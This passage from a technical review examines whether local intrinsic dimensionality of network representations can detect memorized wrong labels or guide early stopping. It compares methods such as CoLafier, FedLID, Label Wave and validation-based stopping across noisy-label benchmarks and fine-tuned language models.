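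On data collected from the web, D2L made little difference. Clothing1M contains a million photographs from shopping sites, with labels taken from the surrounding text, and about 61.5% of the labels are correct. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* reports that D2L reached 69.5% accuracy on Clothing1M's clean test set, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training and 71.0% for the paper's new method. On 50 classes of WebVision, another collection of web images, D2L reached 62.7%, in the middle of the 61.1% to 63.6% range for five existing methods.

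### Noisy-label training by 2025

Accuracy on the same benchmarks has since risen well above the 2018 scores. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) introduced a loss function called ANTIDOTE, which reached 83.2% on CIFAR-10 at 60% symmetric noise after the last epoch. The next best loss in the comparison reached 80.4%. D2L's original score at that noise rate was 72.8%, although with a different network.

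Pretraining has changed the problem more than new loss functions have. *Label Noise* (2024) used labels from human annotators to train only a linear classifier on representations from DINOv2, a large vision network trained without class labels. With plain cross-entropy and no protection against noise, the classifier reached 95.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the worst set of human labels and about 98.7% with the better ones. On CIFAR-100, it reached 83.2% with noisy labels and 92.9% with clean ones.

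Methods designed for noisy labels added little in this setting. The best one raised accuracy by about one point with the worst CIFAR-10 labels, and none beat plain cross-entropy on noisy CIFAR-100. When only a linear classifier trains, the image representations do not change, so their LID is the same at every epoch and D2L has no turning point to detect.

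## CoLafier: scoring single examples by local dimension

D2L uses only the average LID, but each example's LID might show which labels are wrong. Training could then rely on the labels of low-LID examples and discount or replace the rest.

In *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020) tried this on support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. They wanted to resist attackers who flip training labels or alter the examples. Their method computes each example's LID in the transformed space where the classifier draws its boundary. It then estimates how many times more likely that LID is among untouched examples than among attacked ones, and uses this ratio as the example's weight. The method reduced classification error by 10% on average.

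*CoLafier* (Zhang, Hu and Rundensteiner, 2024) brought per-example scores to deep networks. It trains two networks side by side. LID-dis receives an image and its label, and supplies the LID scores. LID-gen is an ordinary classifier that receives only the image. It produces candidate replacement labels during training, and users keep only this network afterwards.

### A network that receives the label

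LID-dis turns the image into one vector and the label into another, adds the two and normalizes the sum. Its last layer then predicts the given label from the result. Because the label is part of the input, the network could predict it without using the image. To force it to use the image, Zhang and colleagues also feed in each image with a randomly chosen different label and train the network to predict the original one.

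When LID-dis receives a cat photograph mislabeled "ship" along with that label, its target output is "ship". But some correctly labeled cats also arrive with "ship" as their random label, and their target is "cat". Cats paired with "ship" therefore have conflicting targets during training, while nearly all cats paired with "cat" have the same target.

CoLafier computes LID from the summed vectors, using neighbours from the same batch of 128. Zhang and colleagues tested the scores on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise and with 20% and 40% instance-dependent noise, where the chance of an error depends on the image. Mislabeled examples tended to have higher LID than correctly labeled ones in all three cases. The paper shows this in histograms but doesn't measure their overlap, so it is unclear how many wrong labels a threshold would catch or which type of noise is hardest. It has no histogram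 for asymmetric noise.

### Following one mislabeled cat

CoLafier trains both networks without weights or label changes for 15 epochs. After that, it makes two altered views of every image, one by cropping and flipping and the other with stronger random distortions as well. It computes LID for each view paired with the given label, and converts the result to a weight:

w = (high − LID) / (high − low)

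Here "low" and "high" are two quantiles of the LID scores in the batch, and CoLafier cuts off w at 0 and 1. The smaller of an example's two weights is its clean weight, the difference between them is its hard weight, and whatever remains up to 1 is its noisy weight. If low is 2 and high is 10, two cats might get these values:

| Example | LID in the two views | w in the two views | Clean | Hard | Noisy |
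|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled "cat" | 3.6, 2.8 | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cat labelled "ship" | 8.8, 7.6 | 0.15, 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

The clean weight multiplies ordinary cross-entropy, and the hard weight multiplies a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. The noisy weight multiplies the loss on a copy of the image that contains a rectangle from another image, with the two labels mixed in the same proportion. The network still trains on the mislabeled cat as a "ship", but mostly through this mixed label.

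CoLafier then decides whether to replace the label. Suppose that LID-gen gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "ship" 0.1 for the first view. LID-dis now receives the view twice, once with "ship" and once with "cat", and CoLafier compares the LID scores of the two pairs, again converted to a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies each score by the agreement between the two networks, which is 1 minus half the summed absolute differences between their predicted probabilities:

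| Label fed to LID-dis | Converted LID score | LID-dis output (cat, ship) | Agreement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ship" | 0.25 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| "cat" | 0.75 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.675 |

The product for "cat" is above the fixed threshold of 0.1 and above the product for "ship". If the same holds in the second view and LID-gen predicts "cat" there too, the label becomes "cat" from the next epoch. The image and its new label then match, so the pair should get a low LID and a high clean weight.

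CoLafier doesn't use the turning point, because it compares examples with one another at the same moment. It needs only mismatched pairs to have a higher LID than matched ones, whether the average is rising or falling. The quantile that defines "high" rises from 5% to 100% over 30 epochs, so at first nearly all labels have a clean weight of zero. Once the quantile reaches 100%, "high" is the largest score in the batch, and a single extreme value can distort the scale. If one example had an LID of 50, the mislabeled cat's weights would rise from 0.15 and 0.30 to 0.86 and 0.88. By that stage, the method relies on having already replaced most of the wrong labels.

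### Accuracy and the missing ablation

The closest rival in the published comparison is DISC, which also selects and corrects individual examples using two views, but judges them by the network's confidence instead of LID. DivideMix sorts examples by their loss and treats the suspicious ones as unlabelled. The human labels come from CIFAR-10N, for which crowd workers relabelled the CIFAR-10 training images. All figures are test accuracies on CIFAR-10:

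| Noise | Ordinary training | DivideMix | DISC | CoLafier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 83.3% | 92.9% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 56.4% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 93.6% |
| Symmetric, 80% | 18.5% | 81.3% | 81.8% | 84.4% |
| Asymmetric, 40% | 77.1% | 91.9% | 94.2% | 94.7% |
| Instance-dependent, 20% | 83.9% | 93.0% | 96.3% | 95.7% |
| Instance-dependent, 40% | 67.6% | 95.0% | 95.3% | 94.7% |
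| Instance-dependent, 60% | 43.8% | 89.3% | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Human, majority vote (9% wrong) | 87.8% | – | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| Human, one worker per image | 85.0% | – | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Human, worst label (40% wrong) | 77.7% | – | 90.2% | 92.7% |

CoLafier is far more accurate than ordinary training in all ten settings, but DISC beats it in six of them. CoLafier's advantage over DISC is mainly at the highest noise rates. CoLafier also used the same configuration throughout, without the noise rate as an input.

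The accuracies for CoLafier and the competing methods that Zhang and colleagues ran themselves are averages of the three best test scores reached during training. If a network peaked early and then memorized its wrong labels, the table would still report its peak score, so it does not show how well CoLafier prevents late memorization.

The ablations remove one part of the method at a time, on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise:

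| Version | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full CoLafier | 94.7% |
| Without the hard loss | 93.6% |
| Without the noisy loss | 91.4% |
| Without the hard and noisy losses | 91.1% |
| Without the two views | 84.3% |

All five versions use LID to set weights and change labels, so the ablations don't measure how much LID contributes. A control would keep the rest of CoLafier but replace LID in the formula for w with another score, such as the training loss or the probability that LID-gen gives to the current label. DISC comes closest to such a control, and its average accuracy is nearly equal to CoLafier's, but the two methods differ in other ways.

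### Why a mismatched pair has high LID

CoLafier's scores are weak support for the migration explanation, in which a mislabeled example becomes an outlier among examples of its assigned class. LID-dis receives the label directly and trains on deliberately mismatched pairs, so its representation reflects the mismatch from the start, even without memorization.

As a simple model, suppose that each class of images contributes its own direction to the summed vector and each label another, all at right angles and of length 1. A cat labelled "ship" is then at distance 1.41 from the correctly labelled cats, which share its image part, and from the correctly labelled ships, which share its label part. With 20% symmetric noise, a batch of 128 has about ten correctly labelled cats and ten correctly labelled ships. If the estimate uses 20 neighbours, all of them are about equally far away, and the LID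 is very high. A correctly labelled cat has about nine near-identical neighbours. If these are at distance 0.3, its LID is only about 1.

The mislabeled cat is isolated in this model because few other examples combine the same two classes, not because its neighbourhood has more dimensions. Asymmetric noise repeats the same combinations, so it should lower the LID of mislabeled examples. CoLafier still did well with 40% asymmetric noise, but without LID scores for that case, it is hard to tell whether LID or the agreement between the networks explains this result.

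### LID in networks that never receive the label

Kang, Hu and Li (2026) provide more direct evidence in *FedLID*, which measures LID in an ordinary classifier. They study federated learning, in which many clients train copies of one network on their own data and a server averages the weights after each round. Five clients trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with 40% wrong labels, drawn from the five classes that another network most easily confused with the true one. Kang and colleagues averaged LID at the second-to-last layer separately for clean and mislabeled training examples, which Ma and colleagues had not done.

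For clean examples, LID fell and then stayed low, with a slight rise near the end. For mislabeled examples, it was always higher and rebounded after reaching its lowest point. The same happened when the classes were unevenly distributed among the clients. The images to corrupt were chosen at random, so the gap must come from training on the wrong labels, not from those images being harder to begin with. The migration explanation predicts this, and the result is better evidence for that explanation than anything in CoLafier.

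It doesn't show whether the neighbourhoods gain dimensions. Each estimate used 40 neighbours from a batch of 128, so many of them came from other classes, as in the 2018 measurements. Suppose that the class clouds are 10 units apart and that a clean image has 12 neighbours at distance 1 and 28 at distance 10. Its LID is 1.4. An image halfway between two clouds has 26 neighbours at distance 5 and 14 at about 8.7, so its LID is 2.8, double the clean image's, merely because it lies between two classes.

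Houle, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, has since raised the same concern about batches. In *Efficient Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation in Evolving Deep Representations*, Houle, Oria and Xu (2026) write that samples this small usually reflect the overall structure of the data instead of the surroundings of each point. They store the shortest distances found for each example in earlier batches and discard them when the representation has changed too much. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, this revealed local properties that were not visible in single batches. Repeating the MNIST comparison with this estimator would better test the migration explanation.

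#### Each example's own turning point

FedLID, the training method built on these curves, does use the turn, but separately for each example. It scores credibility as

credibility = −ln(LID now / lowest LID so far)

and rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1. Before rescaling, an example at its minimum scores 0, and one whose LID has doubled since then scores −0.69. If an example's score is far below the batch average, FedLID replaces its label with the shared network's prediction. A wrong label can escape notice until its LID rebounds, however high the LID already is.

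Credibility is also meant to give clean examples more influence on training. But the published formula adds it to the loss instead of multiplying the loss by it. An added term changes the weight updates only if training differentiates through the LID estimate, and then lowering the loss would mean raising LID.

FedLID's gains in accuracy were small. With unevenly distributed data, it reached 66.4% on CIFAR-10 at 20% noise, compared with 65.2% for plain federated averaging, and 56.9% compared with 56.8% at 40% noise. The standard deviations over three runs were between 0.8 and 2.1 points, so neither difference is convincing. On MNIST, FedLID was ahead by 1.9 points.

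### LID or the loss?

The training loss is a much simpler score, since training already computes it. But the loss on a mislabeled example stays high only until the network memorizes the label, so checking it only once, late in training, can miss the error.

Averaging over training avoids this problem. *Area under the margin* is the network's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other class, averaged over epochs. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) explains that mislabeled examples get lower values because correctly labeled examples push the network away from the wrong label. *LEMoN* (2024) describes a similar score, Datamap, that combines the mean and the variability of the given label's probability over the epochs.

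Confident learning, another method based on predictions, trains extra networks and looks for labels that disagree with their predicted probabilities. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) measured the AUC of confident learning, which is the probability that it rates a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random correct one. On CIFAR-10, with several sets of symmetric noise and human errors, the AUC was between 0.967 and 0.998, which leaves little room for improvement. With human labels on CIFAR-100, it was 0.925. The CoLafier and FedLID papers don't give an AUC for their LID scores, so there is no evidence that these scores find wrong labels better than predictions do.

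*FedCorr* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier federated method, averaged the LID of each client's predictions to find the clients with many wrong labels, then used the loss of each example to find the wrong labels. The LID scores of clean and noisy clients overlapped more as training went on, so Xu and colleagues summed each client's scores over all earlier rounds. They suggest that memorization and their own label corrections both contributed to the overlap.

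Kang and colleagues argue that the loss is unreliable when clients have different mixes of classes, because a high loss may just mean that a class is rare on that client. This is reasonable, but LID has the same problem. An image from a rare class has few others of its class in the batch, so most of its neighbours are far away at similar distances, which raises its estimated LID. Comparing each example's LID with its own minimum removes some of this effect.

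Their accuracy results for FedCorr seem to support the argument, but they may have more to do with the set-up than with the choice between loss and LID. FedCorr reached only 36.9% on CIFAR-10 at 20% noise, far below plain averaging. In three tests with uneven data and more noise, Xu and colleagues had reported 81.6% to 90.5% for FedCorr and 67.8% to 78.9% for plain averaging. Xu and colleagues used a different network and reported the best accuracy during training instead of the final one.

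## Stopping early: dimension against rival signals

The simplest way to use a turning point is to stop training there and keep the network. D2L goes back one epoch and then continues training with altered labels, so its results don't show how well LID works as a stopping signal on its own. A good stopping rule picks an epoch where test accuracy is close to its peak for the run, and does so without clean labels.

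### Validation with noisy labels

Researchers usually choose the stopping epoch with validation data: they hold some examples out of training, check the accuracy on them after every epoch, and keep the network with the best score. If the dataset is noisy, the held-out labels are noisy too. Under symmetric noise this matters less than one might expect. If the network's true accuracy is a, the noise rate is ρ and there are ten classes, its average accuracy against noisy held-out labels is

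(1 − ρ)·a + (ρ/9)·(1 − a)

The first term counts correct predictions on clean examples, and the second counts mistakes that happen to match a wrong label. The total rises with a at any noise rate below 90%, so the epoch with the best noisy score should also have the highest true accuracy. But differences between epochs are harder to see at higher noise rates, since a 10-point drop in true accuracy lowers the noisy score by 5.6 points at 40% noise and by only 1.1 points at 80%. With 500 held-out images, the sampling error of a single score at 80% noise is about 1.7 points, although some of it cancels when every epoch is scored on the same images.

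Holding out images for validation also leaves fewer for training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) measured the effect in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, using CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. A ResNet-18 chosen by validation reached 80.3% test accuracy when they held out 5% of the data and 77.4% when they held out 30%. A signal computed from the training examples, such as LID, would let all the images be used for training.

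### Stopping at the first rise in LID

*Unsupervised Embedding Adaptation via Early-Stage Feature Reconstruction for Few-Shot Classification* (Lee and Chung, 2021) uses LID only as a stopping rule, though in a task without noisy labels. In few-shot classification, a network must sort images into classes it never saw in training, given only a few labelled examples. Each task in the paper has five new classes, with one or five labelled images and 15 images to classify per class.

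Lee and Chung start from a trained network and leave it unchanged. For each task, they train a small four-layer module to reconstruct the network's representations of the task's images from copies with half of the coordinates randomly set to zero. This training uses no labels. The module's output then replaces the original representation as the input to an ordinary classifier. As the module trains, the classifier's accuracy rises and then falls. Lee and Chung think this happens because the module learns features shared by many images before it learns details of single ones.

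After every training step, they compute LID at the module's second-to-last layer from all the images in the task, using 20 neighbours. They stop as soon as LID is higher than it was one step earlier. Unlike D2L, the rule has no window or threshold. It can do without them partly because it uses the same images at every step, so LID does not fluctuate with the choice of batch. To reduce the effect of random starting weights, they train five modules and average the outputs.

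The table gives test accuracy on mini-ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, with representations from a ResNet-18. BD-CSPN is a stronger classifier that also uses the unlabelled images:

| Classifier | One label per class | With adaptation | Five labels per class | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 62.5% | 70.4% | 79.3% | 81.6% |
| Nearest class centre | 64.0% | 70.9% | 79.7% | 81.6% |
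| BD-CSPN | 70.0% | 74.0% | 82.4% | 82.3% |

With one label per class, the lowest LID coincided with the highest accuracy, and the two curves were almost mirror images. With five labels per class, the curves were slightly misaligned. Lee and Chung suggest that a classifier with more examples can ignore unhelpful details by itself, so it benefits from somewhat longer training.

The number of images may also contribute. With one label per class, a task has 16 images of each class, so at least five of an image's 20 neighbours must come from other classes. The LID estimate then partly measures how well the classes are separated, as it does in batches of 128, and accuracy also depends on that separation. With five labels per class, only one neighbour has to come from another class. This would explain why LID follows accuracy more closely with one label per class, but Lee and Chung did not test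 it.

Stopping at the right time can matter a lot in this setting. When Lee and Chung adapted the whole network by training it to solve jigsaw puzzles made from the images, accuracy was 67.2% at the best step but 33.1% once training had converged. But they did not compare LID with any other way of stopping their method. Their ablations remove the random zeros and the averaging but always keep the LID rule. A fixed number of steps, chosen once on other tasks, might have worked as well.

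### Label Wave: counting changed predictions

Yuan and colleagues propose Label Wave, a method whose signal needs no neighbour search. It counts the training examples whose predicted class differs from the prediction one epoch earlier, averages this count over the last k epochs, and keeps the network from the first local minimum. It confirms the minimum once the average has failed to improve p times in a row.

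Suppose k is 1, p is 3, and the counts in seven successive epochs are 9,000, 6,000, 5,000, 4,800, 5,300, 5,900 and 6,200. Training ends after the seventh epoch, and Label Wave returns the network from the fourth.

The count falls at first because the network is learning shared patterns and its predictions settle down. It rises when the network begins to fit wrong labels, which also disturbs its predictions on clean examples. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, the network could no longer classify more than half of the clean training examples correctly for eight epochs in a row. Later the count falls again as the network settles on the labels it has memorized, so the first minimum is the one that matters. Yuan and colleagues' basic set-up used a constant learning rate, so a cut in the rate cannot have caused that minimum.

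On CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% symmetric noise, the networks that Label Wave selected were 0.25 to 0.93 percentage points less accurate than the best network of the run. The gap also stayed below one point with instance-dependent noise, with seven network architectures and with human labels. On Clothing1M, the shopping photographs with labels taken from the web, Label Wave reached 70.1% accuracy and the best epoch reached 70.6%. In two settings, the accuracy reported for Label Wave is slightly higher than the accuracy reported for the best epoch, so the two figures can't come from the same runs, and differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

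Label Wave also did better than validation, mainly because it could train on all the data. This table gives test accuracy with 40% symmetric noise. ELR is early-learning regularization, the training method from the work that proved the two phases for linear classifiers:

| Data and training method | Validation, 5% held out | Validation, 30% held out | Label Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 80.3% | 77.4% | 81.6% |
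| CIFAR-10, ELR | 90.2% | 87.2% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 49.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ELR | 64.5% | 57.5% | 65.4% |

Compared with a small validation set, the gain is only about a point or less.

Yuan and colleagues say that Label Wave is not suitable when there is very little or no noise, or when strong regularization prevents the confused phase. The count may then have no clear minimum. They add that stopping early might not be necessary in those cases.

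### Prediction complexity in 89 MNIST runs

Baygorrea and Gomes tested a third signal, which depends on how confident the predictions are. For each training example, they multiply the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely, by the squared distance of those probabilities from that even split, with both factors scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The product, called statistical complexity, is zero when all classes are equally likely and when one class has a probability of 1. With ten classes, it is highest when one class has a probability of about 0.76 and the others share the rest equally. The stopping rule selects the network from the epoch at which the average complexity peaks.

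Before the 89 main runs on MNIST, they wrote down ten hypotheses and the criteria for accepting them. One was that this rule would lose less accuracy than the better of two baselines: training to the end, or stopping when the training loss levels off. It passed easily, by 16.3 points on average. Baygorrea and Gomes themselves call the criterion lenient, since neither baseline is designed to deal with noisy labels. They later added Label Wave and validation with noisy labels to the comparison. The table shows how many points of test accuracy each rule lost relative to the best epoch under symmetric noise, averaged over ten runs:

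| Rule | No noise | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final epoch | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Peak of complexity | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| Label Wave, k = 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Label Wave, k = 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Noisy validation, 500 images | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Noisy validation, 5,000 images | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

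Up to 40% label noise, stopping at the peak of complexity works as well as the established rules. At 60% it fails because the peak comes far too late. The peak moved from about epoch 6 at 40% noise to epoch 20 at 60% and epoch 32 at 80%, while the epoch with the best test accuracy moved slightly earlier, from 5 to 3.

The network's confidence probably explains the jump. From 40% noise upward, complexity peaked when the average probability of the predicted class was about 0.6. A network that has learned the shared pattern perfectly without memorizing any labels should give the true class a probability of 1 − ρ, since that is how often the label is right. At 40% noise this is 0.6, so the network can reach the peak without memorizing. At 60% noise it is 0.4, so the network can reach the peak only by fitting individual labels.

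Validation had an advantage in this comparison because its images came from the test set, so no training images had to be held out. This is one reason noisy validation looks better here than in the Label Wave experiments. At 80% noise, the loss from using noisy validation fell from 3.8 to 0.8 points as the number of images grew, as expected from the shrinking differences in the noisy score.

Baygorrea and Gomes then ran 280 further, exploratory experiments. Under pair-flip noise, confidence rose so quickly that complexity peaked within the first two epochs. Stopping at that peak lost 4.7 points on MNIST, compared with 0.9 for Label Wave and 0.7 for validation on 1,000 noisy labels. The ranking under symmetric noise stayed the same on Fashion-MNIST and with other optimizers and learning-rate schedules.

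### No direct comparison with LID

None of these studies compares LID with another stopping signal. Lee and Chung tested only LID, Yuan and colleagues did not measure dimension, and Baygorrea and Gomes ranked 16 prediction-based rules that use no clean labels or held-out data. It is therefore unknown whether LID would pick a better epoch than a count of changed predictions, which takes less computation.

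In the MNIST runs, test accuracy peaked before memorization became visible, and Label Wave without smoothing stopped at a median of 4 to 6 epochs. LID would have to turn roughly that early. By then, a rule like D2L's, which uses a window of earlier epochs, would have had very few values to work with.

Smoothing lengthens the delay. When Baygorrea and Gomes averaged the count over five epochs, Label Wave stopped about two epochs later, and its loss at 80% noise rose from 1.1 to 5.6 points. A noisy LID curve would need smoothing too.

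The failure of the complexity rule also shows why tests at one or two noise rates are not enough. Complexity rises and falls during training and peaks at a sensible time under moderate noise, but it tracks confidence. LID could be similarly weak if it mostly tracks class separation. A fair test would record LID, changed predictions and noisy validation accuracy in the same runs, and score each rule by the accuracy it loses. The runs would range from clean labels to 80% noise and include pair-flip noise.

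### Networks that improve while they memorize

All these rules assume that memorization eventually harms test accuracy. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found that in some networks it does almost no harm. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, then added 1,400 automobile images, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. The networks can only memorize the automobile labels, so they used the error on those images to track memorization and the error on 2,000 new cats and dogs to check whether it hurt accuracy.

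The simplest model had fixed random convolutional filters, so only its output layer was trained. The others were two residual networks and convolutional networks with two, four or six layers, each in versions with about 1, 10 and 100 parameters per training image. Training lasted 1,500 epochs at a constant learning rate, without data augmentation.

As expected, test error in the fixed-feature model and the smaller or shallower networks fell, then rose as they fitted the automobiles. In the larger, deeper networks, it essentially did not rise. These networks reached their best test accuracy after they had fitted every random label, and further training reduced that accuracy very little.

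This also held with cross-entropy loss, augmented images and a falling learning rate. It held in a residual network even when 80% of the training images were randomly labelled, although the error the network settled at varied with the share of random labels.

Automobiles are mild noise, though, because every cat and dog still has the right label, and a network could store the automobiles in a region of its representation space that no test image enters. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on 1,400 cats and dogs. With two classes, half of the random labels are correct by chance, so only about 10% of all the labels were wrong. With augmentation and cross-entropy, test accuracy again stayed close to its best level after the networks had fitted all the random labels. With the original training method, the deeper networks lost less accuracy than the shallow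 ones, but some of them still got visibly worse.

Other experiments show large drops in accuracy at higher noise rates. The ResNet-18 that Yuan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise clearly deteriorated after its best epoch. It has about 11 million parameters for 40,000 training images, or nearly 300 per image, so a lack of parameters does not explain the decline. The tasks differ in the number of classes, the noise rate and the training method, and no experiment has separated their effects. For ordinary label errors at a 40% rate, the evidence still favours stopping early.

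### A kernel model of when stopping helps

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová studied what determines whether stopping early helps, using a kernel method, a model simple enough to solve exactly. A kernel method predicts the label of a new input by adding up its weighted similarities to all the training inputs. The kernel is the measure of similarity between two inputs, and it stays fixed while training adjusts the weights.

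In their model, the inputs are random points with many coordinates. A fraction ε of the labels is random, and a linear rule determines the rest. When the numbers of examples and coordinates are both large, the similarity between training inputs i and j is, apart from terms that don't affect the errors,

L · (x_i · x_j)/d + E · [i = j]

where d is the number of coordinates and the bracket is 1 if i and j are the same example and 0 otherwise. The first component compares inputs along straight directions. What the model learns through it carries over to new inputs, so this component learns the shared rule. The second component makes each training example similar only to itself. It allows the model to correct its prediction for one example without changing any other, which is just what fitting a random label requires.

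If E is small compared with L, the model has little capacity for exceptions. It has to bend the shared rule to fit the random labels, and test error eventually rises. If E is large enough, it can fit the exceptions separately, and test error falls until the end of training. Stopping early helps only if

E/L < π / (2·(1 − ε)²) − 1

The right-hand side is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are random, 1.45 at 20% and 3.36 at 40%. With more noise, a kernel therefore needs more capacity for exceptions to do as well without stopping early. The number of training examples affects how much stopping helps, but not this boundary. For a kernel with E/L of 1.9, stopping begins to help when about 26% of the labels are random.

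The capacity for exceptions also limits how strongly the model relies on weak evidence. At the end of training, each direction in the data contributes to new predictions with a factor of s/(s + E/L), where s measures how much the training inputs vary in that direction. With E/L = 1.45, the factor is 0.73 for a direction with s = 4 and 0.41 for one with s = 1. Random labels distort the rule most in directions with little variation, and training fits those directions last. If E/L is small, these directions eventually contribute almost fully, so stopping before then helps. A larger E/L reduces their contribution however long training runs, much like a penalty on large weights.

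A kernel can also have too much capacity for exceptions. Its test error then still falls until the end of training, but ends higher than it could have. Across all kernels in the model and all stopping times, the kernel exactly at the boundary reaches the lowest error, when it is trained until it fits every label. So a network that doesn't benefit from early stopping isn't necessarily a good one.

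Unlike this model, whose kernel is fixed, deep networks learn their representations. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how a large network might reach a similar balance. In this model, a learner can provably fit random labels and still predict well, but the model doesn't explain how LID changes, because LID measured on a fixed representation would stay constant.

### Memorization without a reason to stop

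Memorization is not always a reason to stop training. If LID rose in one of the large cat-and-dog networks while it fitted the automobiles, the rise would correctly indicate memorization, but stopping there would miss further gains in test accuracy. D2L would also start to discount the labels, even though most of them are right.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová did not measure dimension, so we don't know whether LID would rise. If it responds to the memorized examples, it would probably rise, at least in batches that contain automobiles. If it mostly reflects how well the classes are separated, it might stay low on test images, because the network continues to separate cats from dogs. Test clouds also had a relatively low dimension in Stephenson and colleagues' widest networks. If LID stayed low, it would not reveal the memorization, but using it to decide when to stop would still lead to the right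 decision.

Validation accuracy avoids this ambiguity because it measures the harm directly, even when the held-out labels are noisy. If the only goal is the most accurate network, a few thousand held-out examples are the safer guide, provided the dataset can spare them. A signal of memorization is more useful for finding wrong labels, because the network's predictions no longer differ from those labels once it has memorized them.

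## Correct labels: fine-tuned language models and grokking

If a rise in dimension is a general sign of memorization, it should also appear when a network memorizes correctly labeled examples. Fine-tuning can test this, because a network already trained on a large general dataset trains further on a small, task-specific one and can soon fit it perfectly. In grokking, the network memorizes first and generalizes much later, so dimension should instead fall late in training.

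Memorization is harder to measure when the labels are correct. Without corrupted examples, researchers can't calculate what fraction of them the network has memorized, so they have to infer memorization from the gap between performance on training data and unseen data.

### Emotion recognition and dialogue tracking

*Less is More* looked for the signal in BERT, a language model that turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector. The study fine-tuned BERT to sort messages from service dialogues into seven emotions. After each of eight epochs, it estimated the local dimension around the last-layer vectors of a large sample of tokens and averaged the estimates.

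The average dimension was about 9.94 before fine-tuning, fell to 7.25 after one epoch and then climbed to about 8. The curve looked much the same on training, validation and test messages. Validation loss was also lowest after the first epoch and rose strongly afterwards, but with only one measurement per epoch, the two minima may not coincide exactly.

This looks like overfitting, but some of the network's predictions were still improving. The study scored them with F1, which combines the share of a class's examples that the network finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. Macro F1 averages the classes equally, while weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its size. Both scores left out the largest class, "neutral". Macro F1 rose and levelled off after about three epochs, but weighted F1 declined from the end of the second epoch.

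Macro F1 can rise while weighted F1 falls if the network gets better at rare emotions and worse at common ones. Suppose a common emotion has 900 messages and a rare one has 100. If F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.78 for the common emotion and rises from 0.40 to 0.50 for the rare one, macro F1 rises from 0.60 to 0.64 and weighted F1 falls from 0.760 to 0.752.

*Less is More* suggests that the network may have memorized rare examples. But the dimension might also have risen without any memorization, because the network needed more directions to separate the rare emotions. The validation loss can't show which explanation is right, because cross-entropy is very high for confident mistakes. If the probability of the true class drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss on that message doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, although the prediction was wrong both times.

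A second experiment used TripPy-R, a model that keeps a record of what a user has asked for during a conversation. Its text encoder is RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. On validation dialogues, the loss was lowest after 7,500 batches, but the dimension kept falling and the record kept getting more accurate until both levelled off at around 25,000 batches. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have produced a less accurate model.

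Validation loss therefore turned upward in both tasks, while dimension rose only in the task where weighted F1 also fell. This favours dimension over validation loss as a signal, though two tasks are not many. Anyone with labelled validation data could have measured accuracy or F1 directly, so the advantage matters mainly when such data are missing.

The result also depends on the text used for the measurement. In another experiment, *Less is More* fine-tuned RoBERTa to fill in hidden words in 10,000 dialogue examples. The local dimension then fell on held-out dialogues by 1.19 times the spread between tokens, but shifted by only 0.10 times the spread on Wikipedia articles and 0.08 on Reddit comments. Dialogues in the training set showed the same drop as the held-out ones, so the model had adapted to a kind of text rather than to particular examples.

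### Fine-tuning larger language models

In *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, Janapati and Ji (2024) tracked intrinsic dimension in two Llama models with 8 and 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on eight datasets for 15 epochs, with only 1,000 training examples per dataset. After every epoch, they applied TwoNN to the last-token representations of the training prompts and of 5,000 validation prompts, and averaged the estimates over the layers.

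Dimension sometimes fell in the first epochs and then generally rose. Janapati and Ji also found that the models tended to overfit after about four epochs, so dimension should rise late in training if memorization raises it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the smaller model's dimension rose throughout fine-tuning. The model's training accuracy kept improving while its validation accuracy levelled off.

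On other datasets, Janapati and Ji found no dependable relation between dimension and validation accuracy, although large gains in accuracy sometimes coincided with drops in dimension, as in *Less is More*. They also could not confirm an earlier report that better checkpoints in question answering have higher dimension. A rule that worked on MMLU might therefore choose a poor checkpoint on another dataset.

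The training objective can also decide which way the dimension moves. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured effective rank, which depends on how evenly the variance is spread over the principal directions. If p_i is the share of the variance in direction i, then

effective rank = exp( −Σ p_i · ln p_i )

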